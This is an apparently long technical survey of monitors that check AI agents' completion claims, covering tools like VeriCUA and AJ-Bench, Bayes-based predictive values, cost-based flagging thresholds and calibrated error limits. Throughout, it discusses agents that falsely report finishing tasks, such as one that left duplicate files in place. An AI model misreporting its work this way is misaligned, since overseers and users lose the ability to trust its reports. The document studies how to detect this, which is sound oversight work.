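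VeriCUA writes its rubric after inspecting the environment, while the Universal Verifier writes one before it receives the run. Writing the rubric in advance prevents it from being adapted to what the agent did. But a check written in advance may search the wrong folder, as the automatically generated scripts in Sun and colleagues' tests often did. To keep VeriCUA's rubric from drifting toward what the agent did, Sun and colleagues require every essential criterion to follow from the user's request, and VeriCUA uses what it finds in the environment only to decide where to look.

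VeriCUA uses fixed rules to turn its findings into a verdict. The agent's claim that it finished can suggest what to check, but it can't count as proof. With access to the live environment, VeriCUA treats a requirement as met after one confirmation from stored data, and as unmet only after two separate checks refute it. It returns "success" if all essential requirements are met, returns "fail" if any is unmet, and otherwise abstains.

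Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a judge that saw only the last screenshot and with a single generated script that had full access to the machine. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. The table covers OSWorld and ScienceBoard, which consists of tasks in scientific desktop software. It counts abstentions as flags.

| Environment | Monitor | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
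| OSWorld | Last screenshot | 0.72 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 0.74 | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 0.86 | 0.29 | 1.6 |
| ScienceBoard | Last screenshot | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.9 |
| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 0.78 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.9 |

VeriCUA had the highest d′ in both environments, but it flagged more successful runs than the script did. It abstained on 22% of the OSWorld runs and 30% of the ScienceBoard runs, so many of its false alarms may be cases where it couldn't find enough evidence. When it reached a verdict, it was right 89% of the time on OSWorld and 92% of the time on ScienceBoard.

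A hit rate for all failures can mislead. On ScienceBoard, the script flagged 78% of failed runs but rarely rejected a false claim of completion. Although it had access to the machine, it missed these claims because it tried only one check, without first finding out where the application kept its data.

An experiment on Android runs measured the effect of stored data alone. VeriCUA flagged 42% of successful runs when it could inspect only the screen, and 12% when it could also inspect files and databases. It missed 3 of 41 failed runs either way. As with the extra screenshots, the added evidence mostly helped to confirm successes. This is likely under VeriCUA's rules, because it abstains when it doesn't have enough evidence about a run.

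The true hit rate on OSWorld may be higher than the table shows. Sun and colleagues count about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 misses as successful runs that the official script wrongly marked as failures. Correcting only those labels would raise the hit rate from 86% to about 95%. That figure is probably too high, because any errors that VeriCUA and the script share would remain uncorrected.

VeriCUA has less of an advantage when only a recording remains. On 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, it was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model. On the 284 hardest runs, VeriCUA was right 70.4% of the time and the single call 57.0%, but a single call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 69.7%. A better model can apparently make up for a simpler procedure when both monitors see the same recording, but it can't recover evidence that wasn't recorded, such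 as a database entry.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) compares the same models as judges with and without tools. Its 516 agent runs cover web research, file and database work, and office tasks. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state so that a judge with tools could inspect it. On average, tools raised the F1 score for successful runs from 0.59 to 0.72 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

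F1 for successes is a poor guide to a monitor's ability to find false completions. About half of the office runs succeeded, so a monitor that passed every run would have an F1 of 0.67 without finding any false completions. The hit and false alarm rates are more informative.

| Tasks | Judge | Hit rate without tools | False alarm rate without tools | Hit rate with tools | False alarm rate with tools |
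|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | GPT-5-mini | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Files | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| PowerPoint | GPT-5-mini | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Excel | GPT-5-mini | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

Tools raised d′ in every row, such as from 0.5 to 1.4 for DeepSeek on files. The hit rate rose a lot only in Excel. The PowerPoint and Excel figures come from only 42 and 38 runs, respectively. On the file tasks, DeepSeek still missed half of the failed runs even though it could open every file.

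Shi and colleagues found that only about 5% of DeepSeek's errors on those tasks came from failing to use a necessary tool. In 56%, it misread what a tool returned, and in 37% it had the right evidence but reasoned badly. In one task, the agent was told to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each in place. DeepSeek found every duplicate and worked out the strict reading of the instruction, but accepted the agent's version as defensible.

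Access to tools can make a judge worse. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.63 on file tasks when it had tools, although it improved on PowerPoint and web tasks. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. A strong model without tools can also outperform a weaker one with them. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.75 without tools, while GPT-5-mini averaged 0.72 with them.

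VeriCUA's hit rates are much higher than DeepSeek's on the file tasks, partly because the two studies handle uncertainty differently. The AJ-Bench judges decide when they have seen enough evidence, then must choose between success and failure. VeriCUA passes a run only if it has evidence for every essential requirement. The tasks and failures also differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of these rules alone, but it suggests that a monitor with tools also needs a rule about what counts as proof.

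### Cost and delay

The studies measure cost in different units, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| Monitor | What it reads | Cost or delay per run |
|---|---|---|
| Advani's text classifier | Text | About 1 millisecond |
| Advani's language-model judges | Transcript | About 4 seconds |
| Wang and colleagues' simple judge | Last screenshot | About 1,000 tokens |
| Wang and colleagues' simple judge | Up to 48 screenshots | About 3,500 tokens |
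| WebJudge on phone runs | Screenshots, each rated separately | About 71,000 tokens |
| Universal Verifier | Screenshots for each criterion | 65 model calls for a run with 47 screenshots |
| Generated script | Live environment | About 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds |
| VeriCUA | Live environment | About 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds |
| VeriCUA | Recording | 150,000 to 378,000 tokens |

VeriCUA uses far fewer tokens in a live environment than on a recording. The settings differ, but a database query can return in one line what a model would otherwise have to piece together from many screenshots. Writing the checks took about half of VeriCUA's time, but an operator whose agents do the same task repeatedly can reuse them.

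Besides using tokens, inspecting the environment requires giving the monitor read access and keeping the state as the agent left it until the check is done. Sun and colleagues saved a snapshot of the Android device after each run, and restoring a snapshot took about 15 seconds. A live booking system is harder to freeze because another customer or employee may edit the same record a minute later. The monitor should therefore read the relevant records as soon as the agent claims completion, which may take only one query for a refund.

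## Working out what a flag or a pass is worth

Better evidence can raise a monitor's sensitivity and specificity, but an operator acting on a verdict needs to know its predictive value, which is the probability that the verdict is correct. The operator can calculate this with Bayes' rule from the monitor's sensitivity and specificity and the base rate of task failure.

### Predictive values from Bayes' rule

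Let π be the base rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. A share πSe of all completion claims are false and flagged, and a share (1 − π)(1 − Sp) are true and flagged. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the false and flagged share divided by everything flagged:

PPV = πSe / (πSe + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)).

The same reasoning for passed claims gives the negative predictive value (NPV):

NPV = (1 − π)Sp / ((1 − π)Sp + π(1 − Se)).

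The table applies both formulas to the earlier monitor, which has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. In Advani's customer-service data, the base rate is 0.4% for the telecom tasks, 7% for all tasks and 12% for the retail tasks. A test set with equal numbers of true and false completions has a base rate of 50%.

| Base rate | Hits per 1,000 claims | False alarms per 1,000 | Misses per 1,000 | PPV | NPV |
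|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 3.2 | 99.6 | 0.8 | 3% | 99.9% |
| 7% | 56 | 93 | 14 | 38% | 98.4% |
| 12% | 96 | 88 | 24 | 52% | 97.1% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 100 | 89% | 81.8% |

The monitor is the same in every row. On the balanced test set, about nine in ten of its flags are correct, but on the telecom tasks it raises 31 false alarms for every correct flag.

The NPV falls as the base rate rises, so a high NPV is easy to achieve when false completions are rare. At a base rate of 7%, a monitor that flags claims at random has an NPV of 93%. Comparing the chance that a claim is false before and after a pass is more informative. For the monitor in the table, a pass lowers that chance to 1.6% when the base rate is 7%, and to 18% when it is 50%.

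Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, raised the same problem for psychological tests. Their colleagues tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as its predictive accuracy, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*. Meehl and Rosen argued that a test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that test developers almost never reported base rates, so readers couldn't check whether a test met this standard.

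For a success monitor, this is the same as the earlier comparison between the monitor's accuracy and the accuracy of passing every claim. The monitor in the table is less accurate than passing every claim at a base rate of 7% and slightly more accurate at 12%.

### Likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is simpler in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so a 7% base rate is odds of 7 to 93. After the monitor's verdict, the odds that the claim is false are

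after a flag: π/(1 − π) × Se/(1 − Sp)

after a pass: π/(1 − π) × (1 − Se)/Sp.

The multipliers Se/(1 − Sp) and (1 − Se)/Sp are the positive and negative likelihood ratios. For the earlier monitor, they are 8 and 0.22. A flag changes odds of 7 to 93 into 56 to 93, a probability of 38%, and a pass changes them into about 1.6 to 93, a probability of 1.6%. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, recommends the odds form for judging whether a study's conclusion is true, because it reduces the calculation to one multiplication.

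The review *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* found positive likelihood ratios of 6 to 10, similar to this monitor's 8. Among patients who have already been in hospital for self-harm, the yearly rate of self-harm is 16%, so between 53% and 66% of positive predictions would be correct at those ratios. In the general population, the suicide rate is 0.01%, so at most one positive prediction of suicide in a thousand would be correct.

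Likelihood ratios can also be calculated for each rating. In the earlier example of a monitor that rates claims from 1 to 5, 40% of false completions and 5% of true ones got a 5, for a ratio of 8. A rating of 4 had a ratio of 2.5 and a rating of 3 had a ratio of 1. At a base rate of 7%, a claim rated 5 has a 38% chance of being false and a claim rated 4 has a 16% chance. A cut-off at 4 hides this difference because both claims get the same flag, which has a PPV of 25%. A cut-off at 3 would also flag claims rated 3, which are no more likely to be false than the average claim.

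If two monitors flag the same claim, multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if their errors are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Two independent monitors with ratios of 8 would raise the probability that the claim is false from 7% to 83%. If the second monitor always repeats the first one's verdict, the probability stays at the 38% reached after the first flag. Two language models that read the same transcript probably fall between these two cases.

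### Why specificity matters most when false completions are rare

Sensitivity can't exceed 1, so the positive likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/(1 − Sp), which is 10 when the false alarm rate is 10%. The table shows how little a perfect hit rate would help the earlier monitor.

| Sensitivity | False alarm rate | PPV at a 7% base rate | PPV at a 0.4% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10% | 38% | 3% |
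| 1.00 | 10% | 43% | 4% |
| 0.80 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 1% | 86% | 24% |

For most flags to be correct, the ratio of sensitivity to false alarm rate must exceed (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate. This threshold is about 13 at a base rate of 7% and 249 at 0.4%, the rate for the telecom tasks. On those tasks, a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.80 would need a false alarm rate below 0.32%. To be 95% confident that the monitor meets this limit, a tester would need to run it on about 930 true completions, even if it raised no false alarms.

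*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that looks for computer break-ins. Its example is a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. If the software detects every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. Raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000, with every intrusion still detected, reduces it to about 2%.

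Several systems in the published results Axelsson examined had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than the 1 in 100,000 that the scenario required. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring alarms long before that point. Studies of industrial plants suggested that most operators lose faith in a device when half its alarms are false, although nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. The intrusion rate was also assumed rather than measured.

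The problem is milder for success monitors, because even in telecom, false completions are 200 times as common as intrusions in Axelsson's example. But an operator can make it worse by having the monitor judge each step instead of each completion claim. If every run has 20 steps and a false completion has one faulty step, a base rate of 7% per claim becomes 0.35% per step. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, fewer than 3% of the monitor's flags are then correct.

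A high detection rate can distract from this problem. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, reports that only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct at a base rate of 2%. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad citations, but fewer than 3% of their flags would be correct at that base rate because they also flagged many more good citations than GPT-5.1 did.

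At fixed thresholds, the monitor with the higher positive likelihood ratio has the higher PPV at every base rate. Raising a threshold often raises the ratio but catches fewer false completions, so a higher ratio alone doesn't make a monitor better. In the five-level example, flagging only 5s gives a ratio of 8 and a sensitivity of 40%, while flagging both 4s and 5s gives a ratio of 4.3 and a sensitivity of 65%.

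The worth of a pass depends mainly on sensitivity. At a base rate of 7%, raising the earlier monitor's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.95 would lower the share of false completions among passed claims from 1.6% to 0.4%. Raising its specificity from 0.90 to 0.99 would lower that share only to 1.5%.

### A published comparison at two different base rates

Advani reports that a text classifier found four to eight times as many false completions as the best language-model judge when both flagged the same share of runs. The first four columns below show the published results, and the last column is calculated from them.

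| Share flagged | Monitor | Sensitivity | PPV | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Classifier | 51% | 72% | 7% |
| 5% | Judge | 6% | 56% | 47% |
| 10% | Classifier | 72% | 50% | 7% |
| 10% | Judge | 13% | 58% | 45% |
| 20% | Classifier | 89% | 31% | 7% |
| 20% | Judge | 25% | 55% | 44% |

The PPV times the share flagged is the share of all runs that are hits. So is the sensitivity times the base rate. Therefore

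base rate = PPV × share flagged / sensitivity.

The classifier's results imply a base rate of 7%, the same as in the full data. The judge's results imply about 45%, close to the roughly 47% in the judges' test set. Advani doesn't state which runs the comparison used, so this mismatch is inferred from the published figures. The confidence intervals support the inference. When each monitor flagged 10% of its runs, the interval for the judge's PPV was 32% to 79%, about the width expected from 20 flags. The classifier's was only 40% to 60%, which suggests a much larger test set.

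If the base rates differed, the sensitivities are not comparable. When 45% of runs are false completions, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most 0.10/0.45, or 22%, of them, even if every flag is correct. At a base rate of 7%, flagging 10% of runs could catch every false completion.

The PPVs are misleading in the opposite direction. At a flag rate of 10%, the judge's flags look more reliable than the classifier's (58% correct against 50%), but almost half of the runs it judged were false completions. The positive likelihood ratios are about 1.7 for the judge and 13.5 for the classifier. If only 7% of runs were false completions, a judge with a ratio of 1.7 would be correct in only about 11% of its flags.

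The classifier's published figures also seem too favourable for new tasks. Catching 72% of false completions while flagging 10% of runs implies a false alarm rate of 5.3%, a d′ of 2.2 and an AUROC of 0.94. That AUROC matches the classifier's result on a random split of the runs, where the same task can appear in both the training and test data. On unseen tasks its AUROC was 0.83, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.3.

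The equal-variance model allows a fairer comparison. For each monitor, we calculate d′ from its AUROC (0.83 on unseen tasks for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge) and find the threshold k at which

πΦ(d′ − k) + (1 − π)Φ(−k)

equals the share flagged. The sensitivity is then Φ(d′ − k). With π at 7%, the results are as follows.

| Share flagged | Classifier, published | Judge, published | Classifier, recalculated | Judge, recalculated |
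|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% | 30% | 12% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% | 45% | 21% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% | 64% | 35% |

The classifier still finds more false completions, but only about twice as many. These figures are approximate because they assume normal distributions with equal variances. The judge's published results at a flag rate of 10% imply a d′ of about 0.3, whereas its AUROC implies 0.5. With a d′ of 0.3, the judge would catch about 16% of false completions at that flag rate, and the classifier would catch almost three times as many. About 20 flags are too few to tell which value is right. The telecom shortcut may also inflate the classifier's score on unseen tasks.

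### Using the deployment's base rate

Almost any monitor's flags can look reliable when most of the test runs are failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a monitor that compares an agent's internal activations, text and tool errors with those of successful runs. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it caught 63% of failed runs, and 98% of its flags were correct. But 144 of the 165 test runs had failed, so 87% of flags would have been correct even if the monitor had flagged every run.

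Naagarajan and Streif then calculated the PPV for lower failure rates, getting 25% if 5% of runs fail and 6% if 1% do. A stricter threshold halved the false alarm rate to 5% and raised these values to 38% and 10%, while sensitivity fell only to 58%. These estimates are uncertain because the test set had just 21 successful runs, and the published rates imply two false alarms at the looser threshold and one at the stricter. The figures also don't apply directly to false completions, because the monitor was meant to detect all failed runs, including those in which the agent handed the task back.

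Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked this kind of calculation against real outcomes in a different field. Their detector scanned share-index futures for sudden price moves and recorded each one as an economic announcement. Official calendars showed which of these announcements were real.

| Dates searched | Base rate | Detections that were real |
|---|---|---|
| US central bank meeting days | 100% | 100% |
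| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6–16 of the month | 10.5% | 18.3% |

Averaging the results for meeting days and first Fridays would lead one to expect 95.5% of detections on the remaining dates to be real. Bayes' rule gives 17.7%, very close to the actual 18.3%. The calculation used the detector's sensitivity on those same dates, so it wasn't a pure forecast, but it still shows how badly a PPV can transfer when the base rate changes. The perfect PPV on meeting days gave no information about the detector's specificity, because all those dates had a real announcement.

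The predictive values should therefore use the deployment's base rate rather than the test set's. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors for unethical behaviour by agents, does this with Precision@π, the PPV at a stated base rate. The adjustment assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in deployment. If false completions are subtler in deployment than in the test, the monitor needs a new test as well as a new base rate.

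A deployment can also have several base rates. Suppose the earlier monitor judged all 8,762 completion claims in Advani's data and was equally accurate in every domain. It would raise about 1,307 flags, of which about 493 (38%) would be correct. Telecom would account for 373 of the flags, but only 12 of those (3%) would be correct, compared with about half of the airline and retail flags. An operator who applied the overall 38% to a telecom flag would overestimate its chance of being correct about twelvefold.

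## Setting the flagging threshold from costs and base rate

A flag with a 38% chance of being correct is worth checking if a missed refund costs far more than a second look. If the two cost about the same, checking the flag loses money on average. An operator therefore needs the costs of both errors as well as the base rate to set the monitor's threshold.

### Deriving the rule

Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the extra cost of a miss over a hit. Suppose that, given the monitor's evidence, a claim has probability q of being false. Passing the claim has an expected cost of q × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FA. Flagging is cheaper when

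q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

The odds that a claim is false are the base-rate odds, π/(1 − π), times the likelihood ratio of the evidence. The same rule is therefore to flag when

likelihood ratio > β, where β = [(1 − π)/π] × (C_FA/C_miss).

Landy derives this from the values of all four outcomes. These values affect the threshold only through how much better a correct pass is than a false alarm and how much better a hit is than a miss. Landy's example is airport baggage screening. Weapons are rare, which favours a high threshold, but missing one is disastrous, which favours a low one. People set their thresholds poorly in such conditions. Success monitors often face the same conflict between a low base rate and harmful misses.

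The rule is simpler if a review costs the same whether or not the claim is false. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) analyses an agent that can act on its own prediction or hand the decision to a person. The agent should hand over when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of the person's time divided by the cost of an error. Suppose a review costs $5 and an unnoticed false completion costs $100. A hit still costs $5 for the review, so C_miss is $100 − $5 = $95, and both formulas give a threshold of 5%. This assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that the reviewer catches every flagged false completion.

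### A worked example

If scores are normally distributed with equal variances, the best criterion is

c = ln(β)/d′.

Take a monitor with a d′ of 1.2 and the costs above. At a base rate of 7%, true completions outnumber false ones by about 13 to 1, but a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm. These almost cancel, so β is 0.70 and c is −0.30. The monitor then catches 82% of false completions and flags 38% of true ones. The expected cost per claim is

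0.93 × 0.381 × $5 + 0.07 × 0.185 × $95 = $1.77 + $1.23 = $3.00.

The table compares this policy with others. It leaves out the cost of reviewing false claims, which even a perfect monitor would incur.

| Base rate | Policy | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Claims reviewed | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Review nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | $6.65 |
| 7% | Review everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | $4.65 |
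| 7% | Flag if probably false (q > 50%) | 6% | 0.3% | 0.7% | $6.27 |
| 7% | Midpoint threshold (c = 0) | 73% | 27% | 31% | $3.10 |
| 7% | Best threshold (q > 5%) | 82% | 38% | 41% | $3.00 |
| 1% | Review nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | $0.95 |
| 1% | Review everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | $4.95 |
| 1% | Threshold chosen for 7% | 82% | 38% | 39% | $2.06 |
| 1% | Best threshold (q > 5%) | 22% | 2.4% | 2.6% | $0.86 |

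At a base rate of 7%, the best threshold has the lowest cost even though only 14% of its flags are correct. Flagging only claims that are more likely false than true saves little because the monitor then misses almost all the false ones. Setting the threshold at the midpoint costs only ten cents more than the best threshold, so small errors in the estimated costs do little harm.

A large change in the base rate matters much more. If the base rate falls to 1% and the operator keeps the old threshold, using the monitor costs more than twice as much as reviewing nothing.

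The score that corresponds to a 5% probability depends on the base rate, even though the 5% rule doesn't. If the monitor's probabilities are accurate on a test set with equal numbers of true and false completions, the cut-off score is β/(1 + β), which is 41% when the deployment's base rate is 7% and 84% when it is 1%. An operator whose tasks have very different base rates should therefore convert the scores separately for each type of task.

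### When a monitor is not worth having

At a base rate of 1%, the best threshold saves only nine cents per claim compared with reviewing nothing, so a monitor that costs more than that per claim to run loses money. *HALLMARK* similarly concludes that language models, which cost about a hundred times as much as rule-based tools for checking citations, are worth the expense mainly when bad citations are common or when a person filters the flags afterwards.

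A monitor that returns only yes or no can be worse than no monitor even if it is free. Its verdicts are useful only if a flag raises the chance that a claim is false above the cost threshold and a pass lowers it below. In terms of the likelihood ratios, this means

(1 − Se)/Sp < β < Se/(1 − Sp).

The earlier monitor, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, has ratios of 0.22 and 8. At the costs in the example, it is worth using for base rates between about 0.65% and 19%. The telecom tasks in Advani's data have a base rate of 0.4%, so following the monitor would cost $0.57 per claim, compared with $0.38 for reviewing nothing. In the AppWorld runs, where about 71% of completion claims were false, reviewing every claim would cost less than following the monitor.

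A monitor can also add little when false alarms do little harm, for instance because the agent can easily repeat a step. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) studies models that check an agent's steps before they run. It scores each model by its hit rate minus w times its false alarm rate, where w is the same quantity as β. Checking steps in long windows scored best only when w was low, and even then it beat rejecting everything without a monitor by at most 0.03 in five settings and 0.08 in another, on a scale where a perfect monitor scores 1.

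### Decision curves for uncertain costs

Operators often can't say exactly what a miss costs. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed comparing medical tests over a range of plausible costs instead. For each threshold probability, they calculate

net benefit = π × hit rate − (1 − π) × false alarm rate × w,

where w is the odds at the threshold probability, which here equals C_FA/C_miss. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability. The unit is hits, so a net benefit of 0.04 is worth as much as finding 4 false completions in 100 claims without any false alarms. The expected cost per claim is C_miss × (π − net benefit), so at given costs the policy with the highest net benefit is also the cheapest.

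The threshold probability can be easier to state than a cost. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, which means the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. An operator could similarly decide the most claims they would review to find one false completion. If the answer is 20, the threshold is 5%.

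The table gives some points on the curves for the monitor with a d′ of 1.2, at a base rate of 7%. "Fixed verdicts" uses the threshold from the worked example, and "adjustable threshold" uses the best one for each row. Reviewing nothing always has a net benefit of zero.

| Threshold probability | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Review everything | Fixed verdicts | Adjustable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
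| 1% | 99 | 60.6 | 53.5 | 61.1 |
| 2% | 49 | 51.0 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| 5% | 19 | 21.1 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| 10% | 9 | −33.3 | 17.7 | 24.2 |
| 20% | 4 | −162.5 | −31.6 | 11.4 |

*Net benefit in hits per 1,000 claims*

A claim has a 2.2% chance of being false after a pass and a 13.9% chance after a flag, so the fixed verdicts are the better choice only for thresholds between those two values. An operator who is sure that a miss costs 9 to 19 times as much as a false alarm can use the verdicts without settling on an exact ratio. If the ratio could plausibly be as low as 4, the operator needs the monitor's scores to move the threshold.

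The curves can also include the cost of running the monitor. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many cases it would be worth running a perfect test on to find one true case, then subtracting the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. If the number is 200 claims, the monitor's net benefit falls by 1/200, or 5 hits per 1,000 claims. Reviewing everything then becomes the best policy at thresholds of 1% and 2%.

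Decision curves also reveal miscalibrated probabilities, which AUROC misses. If a model divides all its probabilities by ten, it still ranks cases in the same order, so its AUROC doesn't change. But it now reports a 40% risk as 4%, and anyone using a 5% threshold would ignore that case.

### Fixing an error rate instead

An operator who can't give even a range of costs can instead limit one error rate. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the simplest method is to score a sample of true completions and choose the threshold that 5% of them exceed, though the rate in later runs may be higher than in the sample. If the monitor scores a run after every step, each score is another chance for a false alarm. With an independent 5% chance at each of ten steps, the monitor would flag about 40% of successful runs.

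*E-valuator* describes a method that deals with both problems and works with any monitor that scores each step. After step t, it calculates

Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ),

where S₁ to Sₜ are the scores so far, p₀ is their probability density in unsuccessful runs and p₁ is their density in successful ones. Mₜ is thus a likelihood ratio for the whole sequence of scores. In practice nobody knows the densities, so a classifier for each step estimates the odds of failure from the scores so far. Dividing these odds by the odds of failure in the calibration data gives an estimate of Mₜ. The test flags a run as soon as Mₜ exceeds a threshold.

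The threshold comes from a separate set of n successful runs. The method records the highest value that Mₜ reached in each run. A successful run causes a false alarm exactly when this maximum exceeds the threshold, however many steps it had. The method sorts the maxima from lowest to highest and uses the one with rank k, the smallest rank for which

Pr[Bin(n, 1 − α) ≥ k] ≤ δ,

where Bin(n, 1 − α) is the number of successes in n trials that each succeed with probability 1 − α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration runs then give a threshold whose false alarm rate is at most α. For 200 successful runs, with α and δ both at 5%, k is 196. Only four of the 200 runs (2%) exceed the threshold, and the margin below 5% allows for sampling error. The method needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs, which is 59 for these values. With fewer, it never flags anything.

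The threshold can be set without calibration runs. If Mₜ is exact, its average over successful runs never exceeds 1, and Ville's inequality guarantees that a threshold of 1/α gives a false alarm rate of at most α. But the guarantee can fail when Mₜ is an estimate. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, a variant of this method had a false alarm rate of 41% when the limit was 40%.

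The table shows other results from the same test, with the d′ that the rates imply.

| Method | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, with the limit as the cut-off | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| Raw score, with the calibrated threshold | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.8 |
| Sequence ratio Mₜ, with the calibrated threshold | 0.78 | 0.31 | 1.3 |

Calibrating the threshold brought the raw score within the limit but hardly changed d′. The higher d′ came from combining the scores of all the steps. A monitor that scores only finished runs has no step scores to combine, so it can use the calibrated threshold but won't get the higher d′.

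The guarantee covers only the false alarm rate, so most flags can still be wrong. With the rates in the last row and a base rate of 7%, 16% of flags would be correct. The guarantee also holds only for runs that resemble the calibration runs, so a new version of the agent would need new ones.

The operator can use the same method to limit misses instead by calibrating the threshold on unsuccessful runs. For a success monitor, the operator would need at least 59 known false completions to limit the miss rate to 5% with 95% confidence. At a base rate of 7%, the operator would have to label about 840 randomly chosen claims to find that many.

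*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) instead limits the share of wrong verdicts among those its judge gives. The judge checks answers to questions, searches the web when it is uncertain and, like VeriCUA, can abstain if it is still unsure. This limit is weak when false completions are rare. At a base rate of 7%, a judge that passed every claim would be wrong 7% of the time and would still meet a limit of 10%.

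### Cut-offs on a language model's score

Many monitors use a cut-off probability of 0.5, but the same number can mean very different things for different models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared language models with decision models, which answer typed questions with probabilities and generate no text. One test used 292 web-agent runs from AgentRewardBench, about a third of which had succeeded. Each model read the task, the agent's steps and a text version of the last page, then gave a probability of success.

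The table below treats failed runs as the signal and uses the study's cut-off of 0.5. The rates come from the study's precision and recall figures. The last column applies the costs from the worked example at a base rate of 7%.

| Monitor | AUROC | Hit rate | False alarm rate | c | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 0.887 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.19 | $1.99 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 (decision model) | 0.921 | 0.91 | 0.29 | −0.38 | $2.00 |
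| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 0.918 | 0.93 | 0.35 | −0.54 | $2.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 0.933 | 0.97 | 0.46 | −0.89 | $2.32 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.874 | 0.98 | 0.65 | −1.22 | $3.17 |

Kev-4B, a small model, had the highest F1 for successful runs of any model tested. Subramanian attributes this to Kev-4B's threshold, since its AUROC was significantly lower than Opus 5.5's. When Subramanian made Kev-4B strict enough to match GPT-5.6's precision for successes, its recall for successes fell from 88% to 29%. Its hit rate then equaled Opus 5.5's, at 97%, but it flagged 71% of successful runs, compared with 46% for Opus 5.5.

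The calculated d′ for Kev-4B also fell, from about 2.0 to 1.3, so the equal-variance model seems to fit its scores poorly. However, the lower value is uncertain because Kev-4B missed only six failed runs at the stricter threshold.

At the default cut-off, Kev-4B would be the cheapest monitor in the table and Opus 5.5 one of the most expensive. At a base rate of 1%, Opus 5.5 would cost $2.29 per claim, compared with $0.95 for reviewing nothing. Setting its cut-off to flag fewer claims would probably make better use of its higher AUROC. The hit rates include runs in which the agent admitted failure, so the costs for false completions alone would probably be higher.

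### Examples in the monitor's prompt

Examples in a prompt can also move the threshold. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, four worked examples before asking it to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. The model received only text and compared each answer with a reference answer. The researchers kept the 200 answers in each dataset fixed and changed the examples.

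The table shows the results for one of the two datasets, with wrong answers as the signal. Two people labeled the answers, and another language model settled their disagreements. Under these labels, 56.5% of the answers are correct.

| Examples in the prompt | Answers accepted | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0% | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
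| 2 accepted, 2 rejected | 55.5% | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (another set) | 55.0% | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
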